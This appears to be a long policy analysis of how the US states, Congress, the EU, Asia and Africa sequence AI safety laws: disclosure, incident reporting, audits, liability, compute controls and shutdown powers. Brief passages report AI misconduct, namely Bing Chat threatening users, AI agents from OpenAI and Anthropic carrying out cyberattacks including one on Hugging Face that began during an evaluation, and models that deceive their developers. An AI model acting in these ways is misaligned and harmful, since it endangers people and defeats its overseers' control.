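The Assembly committee's analysis explains why a legislature might regulate auditors before requiring audits. It lists several bills since 2025 that would have required audits, none of which had become law with that requirement intact. It also quotes four business groups that opposed AB 1405 and called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". From this the committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, by what standards and with what safeguards for independence.

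That conclusion largely assumes that the opponents' stated reason was their real one. A company that dislikes audits can delay them by asking for standards first. The California Chamber of Commerce, one of the four groups, also opposed SB 813 unless the author amended it, arguing that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to set standards for so many industries. The practical problem is still real, because an audit by an unqualified firm could reassure the public about a dangerous model. A legislature that requires audits before it can tell good auditors from bad ones might get many such audits.

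California regulated companion chatbots in a similar order. Legislators also removed an audit requirement from SB 243, the 2025 chatbot law, before passing it. The law required operators to tell users they were talking to a machine and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. A 2026 law, SB 1119, added independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. California therefore requires audits of chatbot operators but not yet of frontier developers, probably because more voters supported protecting children and fewer legislators were willing to vote against it.

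### What the 2026 incidents brought back

Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom reopened several questions that his 2024 veto had closed. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought forward the deadline for the expert auditor criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. It also directed officials to study four changes to state law: auditors stationed inside frontier laboratories, independent checks of companies' safety documents, a kill switch for frontier models and a wider definition of reportable incidents. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) connects Newsom's change of mind to public alarm over the cyberattacks by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

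By then the attacks had revived a proposal that had been ready for two years, as Kingdon's theory would predict. But the proposals came back in a different order. Audits could build on an existing law, while the kill switch still needed a study of whether it was technically feasible.

The officials delivered an 85-page report in November, and on December 1 Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on its recommendations. McNerney has proposed mandatory safety evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker wants a law on the pace of AI development (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Newsom hoped for a special session, which would let new laws take effect sooner. The decision will more likely fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has said he wants standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" in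 law. If Becerra succeeds, California will have most of SB 1047's safety duties about three years after that bill failed.

Newsom also planned an executive order to let agencies prepare for laws that had not yet passed. He and the next governor largely agree on the aim, though the order looks like an outgoing government's attempt to influence the next one. Such an order saves a willing successor time, but it would do little to bind a reluctant one.

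### New York and Illinois

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety plans and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
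| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| New right for victims to sue | No | No | No |

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. As first passed, the RAISE Act would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought most of the text close to California's. California had already lost much the same duty for a similar reason. Both governors were willing to make companies explain their precautions, but not to ban releases that the companies considered safe enough.

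Illinois copied earlier laws more openly. The California Assembly committee describes SB 315 as "largely mirroring" SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. SB 315 uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, while its 72-hour deadline and fines match New York's. Its main addition is a yearly audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the most significant difference among the three laws. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, while the New York law has no whistleblower provisions.

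Under the Illinois law, the auditor must know about frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But Illinois set up no system for approving auditors. California will decide who is qualified, though it doesn't require frontier developers to hire them. The two laws could work together, because California's criteria are due eight months before Illinois's audit duty begins.

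Illinois shows that a legislature can pass an audit bill before a complete auditing profession exists. Such a bill is much easier to pass once some of the companies it covers have stopped opposing it, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315. Wiener lacked that help in 2024. Anthropic wrote that year that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement but that the right standards were not yet obvious. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory third-party testing and a power to block unsafe releases.

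States that copy a law also copy its mistakes. In California and Illinois, developers generally have to report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their own developers, but with exceptions for some evaluations. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in an evaluation, so a developer could argue that neither law would have required a report. Illinois's governor had signed its law on July 6, days before the attack. In his order, Newsom now asks for a definition that covers such cases, but Illinois would have to amend its own law separately.

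Similarities among state laws also affect the debate over federal preemption. Andy Jung of the technology policy group TechFreedom argued in May 2026 that differences among state laws make them harder to preempt the longer Congress waits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). For frontier models, preemption could also become easier over time. If three large states share most of a text, Congress has a tested draft that companies already follow, and both parties have less to write from scratch.

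### Colorado's retreat

Colorado started instead with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Its 2024 law set a stronger rule, under which developers of these systems and businesses using them would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses would also have had to assess the effects of each system. These duties were due to start in February 2026.

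Governor Jared Polis had signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They couldn't agree on how, so a special session in August 2025 only postponed it to the end of June 2026. In the spring of 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new version mostly requires businesses to tell people when an automated system influences a decision about them and to explain decisions that go against them. It drops the general duty of care and the required assessments.

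Companies therefore never had to comply with the original duties. Colorado passed its AI law before California did, but its duties take effect a year after California's.

### Do disclosure, reporting, audits and liability come in that order?

The three frontier laws fit part of this sequence. All three introduced disclosure and incident reporting together, audits came later or not at all, and none of the laws gives victims a new right to sue. This order has good practical reasons. Large developers were already publishing safety plans before any state required them, so a disclosure law mostly required what they already did. Incident reporting needs little more than an office to receive the reports. Audits are harder to introduce because they need auditors, as are liability laws, which involve trial lawyers, insurers and every business that uses AI.

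The sequence describes the measures that survived, but legislators sometimes tried stronger ones first. California's legislature passed audit and shutdown requirements and a form of liability in 2024, before it passed a separate disclosure law. SB 813 went from liability to audits, the reverse of that sequence. Colorado began with a duty of care and later cut back to disclosure. In each case, a governor, a committee or a later legislature reduced a strong proposal to the parts that opponents could accept.

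Duties also take effect in a different order in Illinois. Developers there must report incidents from January 2027, and starting that year they must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They need not publish a full safety plan until January 2028, and audits of the plan become compulsory the same day. Most of the companies already have a plan, though, because of California.

It is less clear whether an early disclosure law makes a later audit law easier to pass. Disclosure gives auditors something to check, and SB 813 relies on some of the concepts in SB 53. Walker's account of safety laws in the 1960s suggests the same kind of progress. However, disclosure could also reduce the pressure on legislators to do more. California moved beyond disclosure within a year, but there were hacking incidents that year, and nobody knows whether it would have done so without them.

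### The EU's staged dates

The European Union passed one law covering many issues and then had to decide when each part would start. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with bans on a few uses and detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Member governments and the European Parliament added them during negotiations, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had made such models famous. The act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

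| Date | What begins | Original date, if the EU changed it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on uses such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions | |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models | |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines | |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI made to produce sexual images without consent or child abuse material | Not in the original act |
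| August 2, 2027 | General-purpose models from before August 2025 have to comply | |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk AI in products that already need safety checks, such as toys | August 2, 2027 |

The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, a threshold ten times lower than in the US state laws. The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The EU introduced its testing, disclosure and reporting requirements for frontier models on the same day, though for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone who ignored them.

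The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were in the first draft but will be the last to apply. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models late, yet those apply before the high-risk rules. The delay is partly technical. A company that sells a hiring system needs detailed standards to know whether its data and testing are good enough, and the European standards bodies did not finish them in time. California had the same problem with auditors. The general-purpose rules could start sooner because they affected few companies and the Commission had a code of practice written for them.

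In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Some large European companies had asked for a pause, while consumer and civil-rights groups saw the change as deregulation. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It delayed them by 16 months for the hiring, credit and policing systems and by 12 months for the regulated products. The law that delayed these duties also added the new ban on sexual images. EU lawmakers, like Congress with the Take It Down Act, found it much easier to agree on abusive images than on general duties for companies.

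The original act took more than three years to negotiate, while the postponement took eight months. A duty is easier to delay before it takes effect, because no one depends on it yet and companies have not finished paying for compliance. The EU handled liability rules separately, withdrawing one proposal and adopting another.

### Why the start date matters

In Chen and Eraslan's model, a law takes effect as soon as it passes. If a party's first law takes effect only in the second term, the party gains from it for one term instead of two, and the best order may change. In their first example, steering (leaving the party's own most pressing issue for its successor) is worth 3.9 to D, and the obvious order is worth 3.6. If D's law takes effect a term late but R's takes effect at once, these values fall to 2.4 and 1.8. The advantage of steering doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 because D loses less from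 the delay when it passes its second-best law first.

A law's actual start date probably matters mainly because a long delay makes the law easier to pass but gives opponents another chance to weaken it. The delay helps a law pass because companies have time to adjust and legislators can leave the costs to their successors. In Colorado, opponents used the extra chance twice. In Illinois, they have about eighteen months between the signing of the audit requirement and its start. California moved its deadline for expert auditors earlier, but only because a governor who wanted faster action was still in office.

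### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea adopted disclosure and risk-management duties together in its AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect on January 22, 2026. The act also supports the AI industry. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, label some of its output, and manage the risks of systems used in areas such as health care and lending. Developers of the largest systems, which a decree defines by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, must assess risks and monitor safety incidents. The highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

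Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 gives priority to research, skills and the use of AI. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a national plan. Officials can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise companies, but the act contains no fines. Japan can still apply its existing privacy, copyright and product safety laws, but it has postponed deciding whether to impose binding duties specifically on AI developers.

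China began with the services that influence what people read and see. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require some services to register their algorithms with the authorities and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI services that August. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. A rule on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. The government had planned to draft a general AI law but has kept adding narrower rules instead.

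Chinese authorities can check some models before the public can use them, which no US state requires. But China's 2023 rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The three US state laws deal less with what a chatbot writes and more with catastrophe, and they cover some risks from models that developers use only internally. Because the two systems involve checks or reports on different dangers, it is misleading to say that China has simply reached a later stage.

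### Which risks African strategies leave out

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but their strategies show which issues get attention before there is any bill. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African countries and the African Union. They also studied national strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union's continental strategy. They read each document in full and rated how much it emphasised development and safety.

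All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on economic development, but their emphasis on safety varies much more. The study rates it high in Nigeria and Morocco and low in Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania. The risks that governments discuss are mostly disinformation, privacy, biased decisions, cybersecurity and lost jobs. The strategies largely leave out what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, including the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology and the dangers of increasingly capable frontier models.

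One explanation is that poorer countries treat AI safety as a luxury that comes after electricity, health and schools. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree but point out that disinformation and surveillance are already causing harm in Africa. They think governments also favour near-term risks because these have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. No single African government can do much about the concentration of AI power in a few foreign companies, and a minister who raised it would have no obvious bill to propose. Birkland's comparison of oil spills with nuclear accidents similarly suggests that governments favour risks whose harm is visible.

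The ratings depend on the researchers' judgement, and some are debatable. Ethiopia's strategy scores medium-high on safety, but the paper's discussion groups it with countries that focus much more on adoption. Kenya's strategy mentions "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which could well count as structural. The sample also covers only governments that have written about AI, and Iluobe and Selvan suspect that the others pay even less attention to safety. Because the study rates strategies rather than laws, it is better evidence of what governments notice than of what they will regulate first.

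### First, second and deferred issues

The table shows the order in which laws were enacted. The EU row uses start dates instead, because one law covers all three columns. The African row shows what strategies emphasize.

| Jurisdiction | First | Second | Deferred or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Intimate deepfakes (2025) | Investment in Chinese AI (2025) | Safety duties on frontier developers |
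| California | Safety plans and incident reports (2025) | Rules for auditors, and audits of chatbots for child safety (2026) | Mandatory frontier audits, shutdown, liability |
| New York | Safety plans and incident reports (2025) | None so far | Ban on dangerous releases |
| Illinois | Safety plans, incident reports and audits (2026) | None so far | Right for victims to sue |
| Colorado | Duty to prevent discrimination (2024, never in force) | Notices and explanations (2026) | General duty of care |
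| European Union | Banned uses (2025) | General-purpose models (2025) | High-risk systems (2027 and 2028) |
| South Korea | Disclosure and risk management together (2024) | None so far | Fines |
| Japan | Research and coordination (2025) | None so far | Binding duties on AI developers |
| China | Recommendation algorithms (2022) | Deepfakes and generative AI (2023) | General AI law |
| 13 African countries | Economic development | Near-term harms such as disinformation | Structural risks |

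The ten rows represent fewer than ten independent cases. New York's final text and Illinois's law both draw on California's, so the three states are closer to one observation with variations than to three independent ones. California's order might also have been different if the governor had signed one bill in 2024. The jurisdictions also define the issues differently. For example, a "high-risk" system under EU law has little in common with a frontier model under California law.

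These cases are too few to establish how often disclosure comes before audits, or why, but they can rule out claims that something is impossible or necessary. Illinois shows that a state can require audits without first having an approved list of auditors, and the EU shows that the first issue on the agenda is not always the first in force. The next states to pass frontier laws will provide a better test. If they copy Illinois and adopt disclosure, reporting and audits in a single step, the apparent sequence will turn out to have reflected California's politics in 2024 and 2025. If they copy the California text and leave audits out again, even though auditors and a model law are now available, missing standards probably explain less of the resistance to audits than business groups claimed.

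## Which AI safety issue should come first?

Most legislatures have started with the AI laws they could pass, which are not necessarily the right ones to start with. Advocates of different orders disagree mainly about five things: which laws depend on others, how much harm each delay would do, which laws produce useful information, which have a chance of passing, and which would be hard to undo. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still choose opposite orders if one worries most about delay and the other about passing a bad law that lasts.

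### Reporting and transparency

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the first goal of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because governments get the evidence through those rules.

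Casper and his co-authors give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could learn little from the incident. They list 15 process rules that would help, including model registration, risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these rules and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

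They were partly answering an earlier article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policy. But the two sides largely agree on transparency. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also favour disclosure and incident reporting in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which helped to shape California's SB 53. They say existing regulators could deal with some of the dangers these reports uncover. They present their principles as a package, without ranking them, but they warn that early choices about a technology tend to last, which is a reason to get good information early.

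The main weakness of this position is that incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Casper and colleagues warn against trusting a clean record, since the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. If the first serious loss of control over an AI system were also irreversible, a duty to report it would come too late. They answer that many of the 15 rules apply earlier, requiring developers to assess risks in advance, document how they would shut a system down and let outsiders check their work. But those rules include independent assessments, which legislatures have found much harder to pass than incident reporting. Only a narrow law limited to incident reporting would be quick and easy to pass, and it would do the least to prevent a first disaster.

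### Liability

A developer earns the profits from a risky model, while other people bear much of the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants developers to pay for the harm they cause, so that they have reason to look for precautions no regulator has thought of. He favours strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) adds that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A legislative majority has to settle that question before it can write a strict safety rule, but a court can wait until somebody has been injured.

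No company could pay for the worst disasters, so the threat of a lawsuit over one would not deter companies enough. Weil would therefore let courts add punitive damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system that runs a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would receive $20 million on top of compensation, so the developer would pay for the full expected loss. He admits that courts now usually require malice or recklessness for such damages, and that the plan fails if no near miss comes before the catastrophe.

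The model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, is narrower. It would impose strict liability only after at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The institute's best argument is that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence. But the bill would add no liability after a near miss, when the developer can still pay and has time to change course.

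The most serious objection to putting liability first is that it may discourage companies from looking for dangers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects, and finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Casper and colleagues quote typical legal advice that warns companies about what their engineers put in writing, since an email about a design flaw can help the other side in court.

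Strict liability partly answers this objection. A company that must pay for harm regardless of what it knew gains less from ignorance, and can save money by finding a problem early. But the punitive damages Weil proposes would depend on how likely a catastrophe had looked, which gives the company a new reason not to write down its doubts. A law that already required written risk assessments would make those doubts much harder to keep off the record. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise concludes that tort law, the law under which injured people sue, needs to be combined with other rules because it acts only after the harm. Liability would therefore probably work better as a second law than as a first.

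Some proposals would use protection from liability as an incentive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who opt into private oversight receive protection from tort claims over what users do with their models. If Congress enacted this exchange first, it might find the protection hard to remove later. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited nuclear power companies' liability for what was meant to be ten years, but Congress has repeatedly renewed it, most recently in 2024.

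### Government testing and expertise

Ramakrishnan expects tort law to govern AI development mostly by default until stronger regulation arrives. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate models, evaluate them and reduce their risks before anyone gets hurt. This work requires people who know how to test models and, for some dangers, access to secret information. Fox News' *AI raises the stakes for national security*, a 2026 opinion article, argues that only the federal government has the classified systems and expertise needed to prevent the most serious harms. That argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons. The article also claims that states acting alone often have to rely on liability, but this is weaker because the California and New York laws it praises rely on disclosure instead.

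Trahan, who wants to start with a law on catastrophic risk, makes a similar point about staff. She thinks any oversight is only as strong as the people and tools behind it. The main federal testing office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, already exists. So Congress could pay for more testers through an annual spending act, with almost no extra floor time, and write the standards later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Roll Call that Congress could also give the office a basis in law and some authority over frontier models.

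Weil doubts that regulators can do this well. They know less about frontier models than the companies do, and they have to judge a risk before anything happens, while a jury can look at how a particular system failed. He accepts that regulators learned to make nuclear power plants safe, but says nobody knows how to do the same for AI systems of unlimited ability. A company that only has to pass a fixed test also has little reason to do more.

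This is a good argument against beginning with detailed safety standards, but a poor one against hiring testers. The jury in Weil's drug trial would have to distinguish a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe from a 0.02 per cent risk, a difference of $1.8 billion in damages. Somebody independent of both sides would have to know how to estimate the risk. Weil encourages researchers to develop such methods, and a public testing office is an obvious place to do so.

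The two camps' positions also overlap. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives tort law a role both before and after regulation. Weil accepts that government may have to directly regulate security against foreign hackers, and perhaps the release of open models. The camps still disagree about whether to rely mainly on tort law or on regulation, but that matters less for the first law than for the final system.

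### Chips and computing power

The best reason to begin with compute is that a legislature can amend a bad audit law later, but it cannot recall chips that have already been shipped to another country. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains that chips are also easier to regulate than data or algorithms, because officials can detect and count them, sellers can refuse to supply them, and very few companies make the most advanced ones.

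In November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, licensing records showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since stopped its H200 shipments to China. Congress still had time to act on these chips only because the sales had stalled.

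But export limits don't affect models that American companies train at home, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI. The Commerce Department can also restrict exports without Congress, as it did on November 16 with a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through foreign data centres. Supporters of a statute can reply that the same administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and that a limit officials can lift after months of lobbying offers little protection when sales can't be reversed.

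Domestic compute rules, such as a duty to report very large training runs, would reach American developers. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to do more with less of it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want legislators to plan for changing any threshold, including what it measures. Casper and colleagues think a rough threshold is good enough for a reporting duty because, at worst, some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. A rough threshold would be riskier as the basis for a ban.

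National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists measures on chip exports and children's online safety among the AI measures most likely to pass in the new Congress. The case for putting chip exports first is strong if the main danger is a foreign rival, but much weaker if it is an accident in an American laboratory.

### A halt or a shutdown power

Phil Aroneanu, who runs the campaign group Irreplaceable, wants all frontier AI development to stop so that Congress, which moves slowly, has time to write good laws. AP reports that his group began a seven-figure campaign in early December, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Bernie Sanders said the same week that Congress should treat AI development as a national emergency. On this view, a halt has to come first because the technology may advance faster than Congress can pass other laws.

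LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* adds a reason to pause early. Current models can break into technology companies' secure systems but cannot yet cause damage on the scale of shutting down the power grid of the whole north-eastern United States. A pause now would therefore leave the world with models whose failures it can survive and give researchers time to learn how to control stronger ones.

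The usual objection to a halt is that China would not stop. An agreement with China could answer this, but it would require negotiations and a way to check compliance, and an American law alone could not provide either. A halt also needs a rule for ending it. If developers may start again once their models are safe, someone has to be able to test whether they are, so the law would soon need the testing capacity that its supporters wanted to postpone. Such a law is also very unlikely to pass in 2027. Even at the height of its influence, in 1983, the nuclear freeze movement got only a non-binding resolution through the House, and the Senate rejected the idea.

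A standing power to shut down a dangerous model is easier to defend. It places little burden on careful developers until an official uses it, and it lets the government stop a model while Congress works on the rest. But officials need information to use it well. They will act late if they learn of a dangerous model from a newspaper, and they may lose in court if they cannot explain the danger to a judge. This is a reason to pass the power together with incident reporting. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, proposes roughly this, in a plan that combines reporting, an authority to halt models and liability rules.

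### One national rule

Supporters of federal preemption also argue against delay because each year more states pass AI laws, more companies adapt to them and more officials have a reason to defend them. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried in May 2026 that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time, Broadband Breakfast reports. Amy Bos of the trade group NetChoice told Roll Call that AI crosses state borders and its rules should too, but that states could keep enforcing general consumer protection law.

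States passed 144 AI laws in 2025, by MultiState's count, and many of them don't cover frontier models. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a group affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, told Semafor's *Debatable* that about 1,200 state proposals and laws would be a disaster for the economy. That figure overstates the burden, because companies don't have to comply with proposals.

The best argument against a uniform rule is that Congress might choose the wrong one and stop the states from learning that it was wrong. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, calls for "legislative humility" in The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027*. He argues that federal preemption assumes Washington knows better than the states, which is dangerous when the technology changes so fast. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center,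 a law and policy institute, points out in the same article that the FRONTIER Act itself draws on the California and New York laws.

A federal minimum would avoid this problem, and it has some Republican support. Senator Cynthia Lummis told Semafor that she wanted a national standard that states could exceed. But a minimum would not give companies the single set of rules they want. Weil's answer to the patchwork of state laws is strict liability, which involves no compliance steps that could differ between states. A developer would have the same reason to prevent harm everywhere. The rules on who can sue and for how much could still vary, but that is a smaller burden than 50 sets of required documents.

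Congress's experience with privacy law is a reason not to put this issue first. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* notes that Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a comprehensive privacy law while states have gone ahead with their own. One of the main disputes has been whether a federal law should set a minimum or override stronger state protections. If Congress insists on settling the same question for AI before anything else, it could easily end the term with neither a national standard nor a reporting law.

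### A scheduling example

Factory planners face a simpler version of this problem when several jobs are waiting for one machine. Wayne Smith solved it in *Various Optimizers for Single-Stage Production* (1956). If each job takes a known time and costs a fixed amount for every month it remains unfinished, planners can minimize the total cost by dividing each job's monthly cost of delay by the time it needs, then doing the jobs in order from the highest result to the lowest. The table illustrates Smith's rule with invented figures for three AI bills that have to be considered one at a time.

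| Bill | Months needed | Cost of delay per month | Cost divided by months | Chance of passing | Result adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Independent audits | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Liability | 6 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If every bill is sure to pass, the legislature should take up reporting first, then audits, then liability. Reporting is finished after 2 months, and the delay causes a loss of 2 × 4 = 8 units. Audits are finished after 6 months, with a loss of 36, and liability after 12 months, with a loss of 72, so the total loss is 116. In the reverse order, the total is 36 + 60 + 48 = 144.

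Reporting goes first even though delaying it does the least harm per month. Putting it ahead of audits delays audits by two months, which does 12 units of harm, while putting audits first delays reporting by four months, which does 16. A quick bill of moderate value can therefore deserve to go before a slow bill that matters more.

The chance of passing can change this order. A failed bill takes up time and prevents no harm, so we multiply each result by the bill's chance of passing. Audits then score 1.2 and reporting 1.0, so audits should go first, though this only lowers the expected harm from delay from 61.6 units to 60. If legislators also learned enough from a reporting law to write the audit bill in three months instead of four, starting with reporting would again be better, at 58 units. A modest gain in information can therefore outweigh a fairly large difference in the chance of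 passing.

Prerequisites are a bigger problem for the rule. Suppose again that every bill passes, but that audits are worthless until another law sets standards for auditors. That law takes three months and does no good alone, so it scores zero under Smith's rule and goes last. The legislature should instead treat the two laws as one seven-month job, which scores 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86. Liability scores 1.0, so it moves ahead of both. Passing reporting, liability, auditor standards and audits in that order loses 146 units, while keeping audits ahead of liability would lose 152.

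The rule also fails when the harm from delay grows over time. Suppose there is no such prerequisite, but each month without a liability law does 6 units of harm for the first half year, rising to 18 after that because many more companies start using AI agents. The original order now leads to 188 units of harm, while starting with liability, followed by reporting and then audits, leads to 140. Liability should therefore go first, even though it was the least urgent bill by the first month's figures. Supporters of chip limits or a halt argue this way because they expect the harm from waiting to jump at some point and never come back down.

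Legislators can also put reporting and audits into one bill, as several members of Congress have proposed. With the original figures, a joint bill that took five months would give the same total, 116 units, as two separate bills that took six months altogether. Audits and liability would arrive a month earlier, but reporting would arrive three months later. Combining the bills is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more than a month, and if the joint bill stalled, reporting would be delayed too.

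No legislator can measure these costs, and people who disagree about AI will estimate them very differently. Making the estimates is still useful because it shows which numbers people disagree about. For example, two people may disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely within two years but agree on how long an audit bill would take.

### Does a weak first law help or hinder a stronger one?

Smith's rule assumes that finishing one job doesn't change the others. Critics of starting with disclosure doubt that this holds for AI laws. They fear that once Congress has passed something on AI, members will tell voters they have dealt with it, the public will lose interest, and audits or liability will have to wait until the next disaster.

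An experiment on climate policy supports them. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people became less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure, signing households up for green electricity unless they objected. The effect also appeared among people involved in policymaking. It disappeared when the researchers explained how little the mild measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Participants seem to have overestimated the mild measure. Hoes and Gilardi looked for a different kind of crowding out, between two worries about AI, and did not find it.

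The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without new safety tests. It also made restrictions so hard to justify that in 1991 a court threw out most of the government's ban on asbestos. Congress did not thoroughly revise the act until 2016. For forty years the law did little about most chemicals, and its existence probably made that gap harder to see.

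Tobacco is a mixed case. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission decided to require health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. In 1965 Congress replaced this rule with a milder warning on packets only, and barred the commission and the states from requiring one in advertisements for about four years. When that bar was about to run out, Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. But the early laws also hindered later regulation. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, partly because Congress had passed a series of narrower tobacco laws since 1965. The agency did not get that power until 2009.

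Ozone protection went much better. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century, but it also required regular scientific reviews. In 1990, governments agreed to end the use of these chemicals in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. American air pollution law also grew stricter, though more slowly. A 1955 act mainly paid for research, and national air quality standards followed in 1970. In both cases, however, public alarm was growing anyway, so the first law may deserve only part of the credit.

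These cases are too few, and too famous, to show how often weak laws lead to strong ones, but their differences are useful. The ozone treaty produced new evidence and set a date for reviewing it, while the chemicals act put the burden of proof on the government and set no such date. The 1965 tobacco law took powers away from other regulators, and Congress returned to the issue because part of the law expired.

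Some evidence suggests that AI disclosure laws can lead to stronger ones. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* observes that Congress often borrows from what states have already built, and Trahan now treats the transparency rules she once hoped for as a minimum. Casper and colleagues expect the evidence from disclosure to lead to stronger laws. Their answer to companies that complain reporting duties could lead to stricter rules is that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators that stricter rules were necessary.

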